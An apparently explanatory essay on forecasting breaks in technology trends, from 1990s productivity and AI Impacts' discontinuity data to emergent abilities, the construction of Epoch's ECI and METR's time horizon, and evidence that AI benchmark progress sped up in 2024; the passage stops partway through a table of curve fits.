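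European firms could buy the same computers as American firms, yet Jimeno and colleagues report that growth in output per hour in the 15 countries then in the European Union fell from 2.3% a year in 1980–94 to 1.4% afterwards. They found breaks towards slower growth in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, though Spain's came in the mid-1980s. They found no clear break in Britain. Most of the gap with the United States arose in industries that did not make the technology. Computers may have been necessary for the American speed-up, but they were clearly not enough. Differences in management, regulation or competition probably mattered too.

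### The end of the fast growth

There were signs that the improvement had stalled even before most people stopped talking about a new economy. *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity*, which used data up to 2004, found that the acceleration of the 1990s seemed to have reached a plateau. A 2014 study by the economist behind the 1973 and 1997 dates found that fast growth had ended around 2004. The financial crisis came several years later, so it could not have been the cause. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it intensively, and underlying growth returned to roughly its 1973–95 pace.

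This strengthens the case that the technology caused the speed-up, because the industries that had gained most from it also slowed down most. It also suggests that productivity grew quickly while firms reorganised their stock control, ordering and distribution around computers, which they could do only once. After that, they kept the gains but needed something new to keep growing at the same speed.

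In round numbers, output per hour grew by 1.5% a year before the speed-up, 3% during it and 1.5% again afterwards. Nine years at the higher rate leave productivity 14% above the old trend, and it stays there. Over half a century this looks like a jump that took nine years, but to a forecaster in 2000 it was a change in slope. Forecasts based on the old trend had been too low and would remain so for several more years.

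Forecasts based on the new trend were then wrong in the opposite direction. Anyone who in 2004 extended 3% growth for another ten years would have made a forecast about 16% too high. The Commerce Department had mentioned predictions of a "long boom" lasting a quarter of a century, but the break tests could show only that growth had been faster since about 1997. Fernald had allowed for a later slowdown in 2007, noting that technologies such as electricity and computers may affect growth persistently but perhaps not permanently.

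## How often do technologies depart from their trends?

To judge a new claim that a technology has broken its trend, a forecaster needs a *base rate*, the share of comparable trends that jumped or changed slope over a given period. Electric motors, shipping containers and the internet can't supply one, since they are famous partly because people believed they had broken a trend. The research group AI Impacts looked for a base rate to learn whether AI was likely to advance in sudden leaps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends (37 in one of its counts), from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

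### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how early it arrived:

jump in years = (new record − last record) / past rate − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 then represents 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the past rate as the average rate of progress between an earlier record and the last one. AI Impacts chose the earlier record and the shape of the trend by eye. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, the jump is zero if a technology makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once.

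By this measure, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. They had 88 such jumps in total, 39 of them of a century or more, but many are trivial. For example, the Washington Monument was only 6% taller than the record from 1311, but it counts as a jump of 106 years because height records had risen by only about 1.4 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC.

To remove such cases, a researcher judged whether each jump was a clear departure from an established trend. Only 20 of the 88 passed, and AI Impacts calls these *robust*. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that caused a robust jump of more than a century. The table gives the size of each jump in AI Impacts' data, and the size the same data imply if the past trend is always assumed to be exponential.

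| Event | Metric | Jump in years | If exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height | 8,510 | 8,510 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | 416 | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,083 | 203 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,329 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 61 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | 101 |
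| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 6,802 | 6,802 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 524 | 28 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | 33 |

The bridge example shows how the two columns are calculated. The longest span grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, an average of 12.4 feet a year. Two years later, the George Washington Bridge added 1,651 feet. That much growth would take 134 years at the earlier rate, so subtracting the two years that passed gives a jump of 132 years. The earlier growth can also be measured as 1.1% a year. At that rate, the 89% increase would take 56 years, which gives a jump of 54 years.

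If past progress is assumed to be exponential, only five of the ten events still represent at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, one of them barely. AI Impacts treated the trends for the other five as linear because their earlier records did not clearly curve upwards. But people who forecast AI nearly always assume exponential growth, so the last column is more useful to them.

Fitting other curves to the past trend removes more of the jumps. Two measures of British warship size account for 19 of the 88 jumps, and Grace notes that all 19 disappear if the trend is a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. The Great Eastern's jump also shrinks, from about 400 years to 11 or 13. These results are weak evidence for the hyperbola, which implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s.

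Whether a technology departs from its trend depends just as much on the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons raised explosive power per unit of weight by the equivalent of nearly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

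### From a list of jumps to a base rate

AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions for trends from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, then studied those with usable data. The group says that it was looking for jumps and that its figures are at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are elsewhere. Grace still came to think that jumps are more common than she had believed, partly because the team found many in places where it wasn't looking for them.

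The early data are thin. AI Impacts suspects that two cotton gins from the 1700s look like jumps of over a thousand years each because its data are missing the machines that came before them. Grace's report also contains mistakes, such as putting the altitude record before the Paris Gun at about one mile when the group's own data put it at 17 kilometres. Grace expects further errors but would be surprised if they added or removed more than three of the large robust events.

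Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump at some point. That figure is hard to use because some records cover a few years and others millennia. AI Impacts also gives an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year. Thousands of nearly empty early years pull such averages down, so the period since 1900 is more useful. It contains ten robust jumps of ten years or more. If all 38 records covered the whole period, the rate would be about 0.2% per trend per year. Many are shorter, so the true rate may be twice as high.

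Slope changes were about as common. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 jump, compared with 0.41 before. At least 14 of the 20 trends with a jump therefore also had a sharp slope change, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without a jump.

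Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of it is probably an artefact. If progress speeds up between two widely spaced records, the second record looks like a jump. Not every jump leads to faster progress. Nobody built a ship bigger than the Great Eastern for about forty years, and after the burst of pyramid building, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

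### Does attention make progress smoother?

A common objection to using these figures for AI is that jumps happen where nobody is trying hard. One eccentric project can beat the record by a wide margin when few people care about the metric. If thousands of engineers had been working to improve it, they would have found the easy gains early and progress would have come in small steps.

Grace lists this as an open question, but some of the results are relevant to it. AI Impacts separated *features*, which are desirable but not the main purpose of a technology, from measures of how well the technology does its job. The table counts all jumps, whether or not they are robust.

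| Kind of metric | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This fits the objection. Shipowners wanted profitable ships, not the largest possible ones, and the Great Eastern lost money for years. Grace suggests that the German army could have built something like the Paris Gun earlier but had no reason to until it wanted to frighten Parisians. Still, six performance trends are a very small sample. Even if 39% of such trends had a large jump, a sample that size would include no large jumps about one time in twenty.

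The Atlantic crossing is the best counterexample. Shipping lines had competed for the speed record for about eighty years, yet the record still jumped in 1919. According to Grace, aircraft had been improving steadily but could not set the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft was already about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Once aircraft could fly far enough, 16 years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks someone following rocket speeds could have predicted it.

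Attention therefore probably smooths the progress of an established method, but it does little to prevent a jump when a different method has been improving without affecting the metric. A sudden increase in attention can also cause a jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

### How far a normal trend wanders

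The other approach is to measure how far ordinary forecasts miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so shocks to cost are permanent. The average yearly change is μ, and the shocks around it have standard deviation K. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. Its expected squared error is

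K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ future shocks, which add up. The second comes from not knowing the true drift. The average of m past changes misses it by about K/√m a year, and over τ years that error is multiplied by τ. A 20-year forecast has a typical error of 10K with five past changes and 5.7K with 33. If K also has to be estimated from a short record, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

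Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by *hindcasting*, which means standing at a past date and forecasting with only the data available then. They used 53 technologies and five past changes at a time, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because a good year tends to follow a good year. If a share θ of each shock repeats in the next year, the expected squared error becomes

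K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0.63, the model matched the hindcast errors well. The fit is a little less impressive because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match those errors, while direct estimates from the individual series average about 0.25. Changes in a trend's slope would also make the errors larger, so the higher value may partly reflect such changes.

Farmer and Lafond say their data contain several clear structural breaks, but that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. Forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, as we would expect if rates of progress are mostly stable.

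Their sample makes the method look better than it should, because they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, for showing no significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The sample is also narrow, since 39 of the remaining 53 technologies are chemicals or metals.

### Is this departure unusual?

A forecaster can use the formula to judge whether a departure from trend is surprising. By 2013, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in solar module prices, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. The forecast for ten years later is e^(−1), or 37% of the 2013 price. With θ = 0.63, the standard deviation of the log error is 0.73, so the 95% range runs from 9% to 153% of the 2013 price.

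Suppose the price falls to 20%. The log of 0.20 is −1.61, which is 0.61, or 0.8 standard deviations, below the forecast. Misses at least that large should happen about 40% of the time even if the process hasn't changed, though someone would surely call this one a solar revolution. If the price instead halved in a single year, it would be 3.9 standard deviations below the forecast, and the old trend would be a poor explanation.

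Slope changes are harder to detect in a volatile series. If solar's rate of progress permanently doubled, its price would take about thirty years to leave the 95% range. Transistor costs fell much faster relative to their volatility (μ = −0.50, K = 0.24), so a doubled rate would show within a year or two.

Predicting costs from experience instead of time rarely improves the forecasts. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the forecast errors of Wright's law with those of the time trend and finds that in most cases they have the same sign and a similar size.

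*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard S-curve fits put the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible. A forecaster who uses such a fit will repeatedly see the technology exceed the forecast, which looks like a regime change but comes from the fitting method.

### What prior do these studies justify?

One study found 88 jumps and the other found that a simple random walk works well, but they mostly measured different things. AI Impacts tracked records, which a single extraordinary object can set, while Farmer and Lafond tracked unit costs, which usually reflect a whole industry. For a typical technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample that improves by 10% a year, a ten-year jump within one year would be a shock of about ten standard deviations. They found little evidence of such extreme shocks in the forecast errors, but their data series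 add up to only about a thousand years, too few to rule out one jump every few centuries.

For a record in some feature of a product, a reasonable prior is therefore a 2 to 4% chance per decade of a robust jump worth ten years or more of progress. For unit costs, and for performance that many people are working to improve, 1% or less is more sensible, unless a rival method is approaching a threshold. There were 15 sharp slope changes in the 38 trends in the AI Impacts study. If a typical record there covers a century, that comes to about 4% per decade, and selection probably inflates the figure. Faster progress is much more likely after a robust jump, with a chance of perhaps a third to a half.

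These priors fit AI badly in one respect, the size of the jump. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is a 145,000-fold increase. A model that tripled the record overnight would be less than a year ahead of trend, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either of its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, but in such fast-moving fields that is weak evidence about the smaller jumps people now argue over. To judge these smaller jumps, a forecaster has to estimate K from the AI series itself and check how far that series normally strays from its trend.

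## Can the choice of unit create or hide a break in AI capability?

Measuring how far an AI series normally strays from its trend assumes that a given distance on the scale always means the same amount of progress. That assumption is safe for solar module prices, which are measured in money. AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers build its scales from test results. How they build a scale can make steady progress look like a break or hide a real one.

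### The dispute over emergent abilities

The problem became widely known through a debate about the size of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if large models have it but small ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. They collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

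The flat part of such a curve can mislead as much as the jump. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's much larger PaLM later did better than chance without a major change in design.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps reported in language models' abilities came from how answers were scored. A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. If each token is correct with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L tokens are correct, then accuracy is roughly p^L, assuming that errors are independent, which is not quite true.

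The same formula applies to any task with many steps. If a task needs 50 correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% increases the success rate from 0.5% to about 60%. The table shows a model whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Average steps correct out of 50 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40.0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 45.0 | 0.5% |
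| 2 | 5% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 48.8 | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 49.4 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.625% | 49.7 | 73% |

A chart of correct steps shows progress levelling off, while a chart of completed tasks shows almost no progress for a year and then a surge. Small tests exaggerate the surge because a low success rate can show up as zero. In year 1, the model has a 60% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks.

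Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method created the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability. When they kept the models' answers but counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the results without jumps used the same metrics. The rescored answers are better evidence, because only the scoring changed.

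### When the threshold is real

Multiple-choice questions work similarly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, expresses the measured ability as P(Z > τ), the probability that a hidden score Z exceeds a threshold τ. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly.

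But the hurdle remains, and the post does not accept that all emergence is a mirage. Reasoning tasks often need a long chain of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. Wei makes the same point with arithmetic in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no use. In the table above, a customer who pays only for completed tasks gets almost nothing in year 1 and a useful product by year 4.

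The usefulness of a technology can change abruptly while its rate of improvement stays the same. A forecaster would see the change coming by tracking the error per step, but not by tracking completed tasks. However, the forecaster has to find the smooth measure first. Wei objected that smooth measures had not predicted jumps in accuracy in practice. They improved while accuracy was still at chance, but did not show when it would start to rise. On one transliteration task, even the smooth measure had a large kink.

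Later work found more jumps that do not depend on the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and compared their exam results with their *loss*, the average error in predicting the next token. Exam performance rose sharply only once the loss fell below a certain point. The same pattern appeared in two continuous metrics, the probability a model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities.

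*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines small models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with each size trained ten times from different random starting points. In a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two saved versions of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at a different time in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with changes in the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it uses. Copying the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability.

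This is strong evidence that a single skill can appear abruptly, at least in small models, but weaker evidence about overall capability. If 1,000 skills each appeared suddenly, at independent random times over three years, about 28 would appear each month, give or take five, and their total would rise quite smoothly. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

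### How ECI and the time horizon are built

Claims about the overall pace of AI progress mostly rest on two measures that combine many tasks. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before new models score close to the maximum, so ECI joins many of them into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that

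score = σ(α(C − D))

Here the score is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic S-curve, which levels off at 1, or 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

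Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models tested on two benchmarks put both on the same scale. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 73% on the old benchmark has a capability of 1. If the same model scores 12% on the new benchmark, the new benchmark has a difficulty of 3. A later model that scores 73% on the new benchmark then has a capability of 4, even if it was never tested on the old one.

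Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

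The other measure is METR's time horizon, which uses a 50% success rate. Professional engineers attempt each software task under timed conditions, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it uses an expert's figure instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic regression,

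log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

where t is the human time in minutes and p is the chance that the model completes a task of that length. The number b measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and a sets the overall level. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). With a = 6 and b = 1 it is 64 minutes, and the model completes 88% of 16-minute tasks and 12% of tasks that take about four hours.

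According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), the 64 minutes refers to the amount of human labour in the task. It does not mean that the model can work alone for that long. The estimate also depends on details of the fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. If time horizons double every seven months, a 20% reduction equals about two months of progress. The larger reductions for recent models also made the trend slightly flatter.

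### Do equal distances mean equal progress?

A claim that progress has accelerated compares the sizes of gains, so it needs a scale with *equal intervals*. A thermometer has such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 30 to 40. Positions in a race give only an order, because the winner may have finished a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up.

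Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 on ECI should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150, and that a change in slope means faster or slower progress. Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that neither ECI nor the time horizon can support such claims. Lewis accepts that both put AI models in roughly the right order. But the distances between the models depend on assumptions, and an acceleration on either scale may result from those assumptions too.

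Figures from Ho and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. On their capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, so the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is about five times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. They also fitted a formula that converts capability (C) into a time horizon, e^(3.69C − 4.58), which gives roughly 4, 7 and 181 minutes. Measured in minutes, the second gain is 53 times the first. The models rank in the same order on both scales, but the data don't establish which distances between them are right.

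The distances between models' ECI scores depend on the choice of S-curve. Suppose a model's successors score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark in successive years. With the logistic curve that Epoch uses, capability rises by the same amount every year. With an equally conventional curve based on the normal distribution, the last gain is about a fifth smaller than the first. Lewis is probably right that this makes little difference to the overall picture, because many overlapping benchmarks limit how much the choice of curve can change the scale.

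Lewis's more serious objection is that people design benchmarks around current AI models. For TruthfulQA, an early example, the creators chose questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, while the largest model in DeepMind's Gopher family beat chance by more than 20 percentage points. Some of that gap may exist because the questions targeted GPT-3's mistakes rather than Gopher's. Epoch AI prefers "unsaturated" benchmarks, on which current models still have room to improve. Since 2024, many of the new ones have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models.

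Moving to new benchmarks can distort the trend if their slopes also differ. Epoch AI notes that on a benchmark with a steep curve, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Suppose a new benchmark has a true slope of 2, but the fit estimates 1.5 because few models have taken both the old and new tests. A rise in the score from 27% to 73% then counts as 1.33 units of progress when the real gain was 1, so progress seems to speed up by a third when the frontier moves onto the new benchmark. Overestimating the slope would understate progress and hide a real acceleration.

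Lewis suspects a similar problem in METR's data, which combine very short tasks with much longer ones. If so, ECI and the time horizon may share a fault, and the faster progress both show from 2024 is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems. Lewis also suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Steady gains in AI ability would then produce exponential growth in time horizons, because the horizons are measured in human time.

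### What rescaling cannot explain away

A critic who allows any scale that preserves the order of capability levels can remove any acceleration. If the frontier always rises, we can label each level with the date on which AI models first reached it, and progress becomes a straight line. That scale is useless because it makes every such history look steady. A better test is whether a change shows up on all the scales that someone could have defended in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly advises that a claim about emergent abilities is stronger if it survives a change of metric, of test questions and of prompt.

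A sudden change in a trend is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. When we redraw a trend on a new scale, its slope at each point is multiplied by how much the new scale stretches that level of capability. If the slope suddenly doubles and the stretch varies smoothly, the slope on the new scale suddenly doubles too. The scale could explain a sharp kink only if it had a kink of its own at exactly the level the frontier had reached on that date, as might happen where two benchmarks are joined. A gradual acceleration is much weaker evidence of a real break because a gentle curve in the scale is enough to produce it.

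One can test for a seam in the scale by comparing when different companies' models speed up. If the kink is in the scale, each company's models should speed up when they reach the level where it appears, which will happen at different dates. If something changed in the process, such as a new training method that spread quickly, companies at different levels should speed up at about the same date. The test does not depend on equal intervals, but it will often be inconclusive with only a few models per company.

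Epoch could also recalculate ECI with other S-curves, or score each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expects the 2024 speed-up to survive both checks, though a little weaker in the second. That result would largely remove the worry about the choice of curve and reduce the worry that tests are designed around current models. The remaining disagreement would be about whether test scores measure what people mean by capability, which recalculating ECI can't settle.

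Others think ECI is the safer scale for judging the pace of AI progress. A comment under the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, argues that if progress is linear, ECI is much more likely than the logarithm of METR's time horizon to show it as linear. The reason given is that ECI gives credit for progress on benchmarks that other models find difficult, across several fields, while the time horizon measures progress on longer coding tasks. That breadth is an advantage, but it does not make equal increases in ECI represent equal gains in capability.

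### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a human needs for a task, t, makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's own data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and the same for every AI model. The curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. On average, a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI models than a 2-minute one.

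Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a log scale.

As an exaggerated example, suppose each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty, but only a quarter of a unit between 2 and 32 minutes. A developer whose models gain exactly one unit every six months will have successive time horizons of 30 seconds, 1 minute, 2 minutes, 32 minutes, 64 minutes and 128 minutes. The sixteenfold jump in the middle comes entirely from the unit. The range between 2 and 32 minutes can also hide a break. If the developer gains half a unit every six months within that range, its time horizon quadruples each time. If its progress then speeds up to one unit every six months as it leaves the range, its time horizon only doubles each time, so the chart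 shows a slowdown even though progress has sped up.

The evidence for the flat stretch is good. Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from six AI models, mostly from around the time of GPT-4, with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

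This does not mean that METR's chart has the sixteenfold jump. One version of the new method also gives each AI model an ability score that is not converted into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected time horizons do. METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, so its chart effectively plots ability, with the axis labeled in minutes. The flat stretch by itself is therefore a poor explanation for any acceleration on METR's chart. Corrected time horizons would make progress before the reasoning models look faster, which would shrink or hide a later acceleration.

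However, the ability scores do not resolve Lewis's objection, because they rely on the same S-curve and the same slope for every task. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, since the estimates do not depend on release dates.

Adding longer tasks may distort the trend in new ways. METR's current tasks take people up to about 30 hours, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that AI models had already nearly saturated them. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks should continue the straight-line trend. If the trend bends soon after METR adds such tasks, the cause may be the tasks rather than a change in AI capability.

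### Which statements survive a change of scale?

A change of scale that preserves the order of AI models leaves some common claims untouched and can reverse others.

| Statement | Survives? |
|---|---|
| Model A scores higher than model B | Yes |
| One company overtook another in March | Yes |
| Open models reach the frontier's level nine months later | Yes |
| A company covered the same range in half the time its rival took | Yes |
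| Capability rose more this year than last year | No |
| The rate of progress has doubled | No |
| The gap between two companies, in points, has narrowed | No |
| Progress sped up suddenly on a particular date | Only if the scale has no kink at that level |

Comparisons of distance along the capability axis depend on the choice of scale, but comparisons of levels or dates do not. A forecaster can often use the second kind instead of the first. Suppose open models took twelve months to match the frontier's 2024 level and six months to match its 2025 level. The delay has halved on any capability scale, even if the gap in ECI points has grown.

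Even a ranking of models can change if the tasks change. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Adding more coding tests to an index could therefore move a Claude model above a Gemini model that had ranked higher.

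## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before on both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Several analysts have tested whether the change is real. Their results make it likely that scores on mathematics and programming tests began to rise about twice as fast, but are much weaker evidence about exactly when this happened, why, or whether other abilities sped up too.

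### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI made the first estimate, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that met at a break date. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

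The bent line also had the lower BIC, 47.0 against 50.4 for a single straight line. Epoch AI calculates that this makes the data 5.7 times as likely under the bent line, which is only moderate evidence. In the AI Impacts records, sharp slope changes occurred at a rate of about 4% per decade, or 1.6% in four years. A forecaster who starts from 1.6% and multiplies the odds by 5.7 gets about 8%. Someone who thinks AI trends change more often should start higher, but this one fit isn't enough to settle whether progress sped up.

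Epoch AI then resampled the data 2,000 times. The bent line had the better BIC score in about 80% of the samples. The 90% intervals for the rate of progress do not overlap, at 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. The interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. Either the estimated date is too early or something other than reasoning models started the speed-up. Epoch AI also did not compare the bent line with a smoothly accelerating curve, which can be mistaken for a break.

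### Why a later estimate gives 6 and 14

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI split the models by type instead of by date. The line through the ten record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 rises by 6 points a year. The line through 13 record-setting reasoning models, starting with o1-mini, rises by 14 points a year.

The post-break rate is lower in the later study mainly because its two trend lines do not have to meet. The line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a jump equal to about nine months of non-reasoning progress. In the first study, the lines had to meet, so the second line's slope included this jump as well as the growth after it, which made it steeper.

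The two studies give different rates for the earlier period because they start at different dates. The first study includes a rapid rise from 104 points in December 2021 to 119 in March 2022. The later study starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, and over the next year the record rose by only 0.3 points.

That flat year also makes the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models look larger than it is. The non-reasoning average of 6 points a year combines a year of almost no progress with a year of fast progress. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points, nearly the rate for reasoning models. Non-reasoning models seem to have sped up too, which fits a break in the spring of 2024. Developers may already have been using reinforcement learning on code and mathematics before they trained models to reason at length.

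However, the finding that progress was flat in 2023 depends heavily on GPT-4's score of 126, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, progress that year was not flat.

### Scoring curves by their forecasts

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April between these two estimates, tested which curve would have forecast best on four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. In WeirdML, a model works on unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The study fitted eight curves to each metric, where *t* is time and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

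| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for each type of model | can jump and change |
| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to bend it | can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises |
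| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

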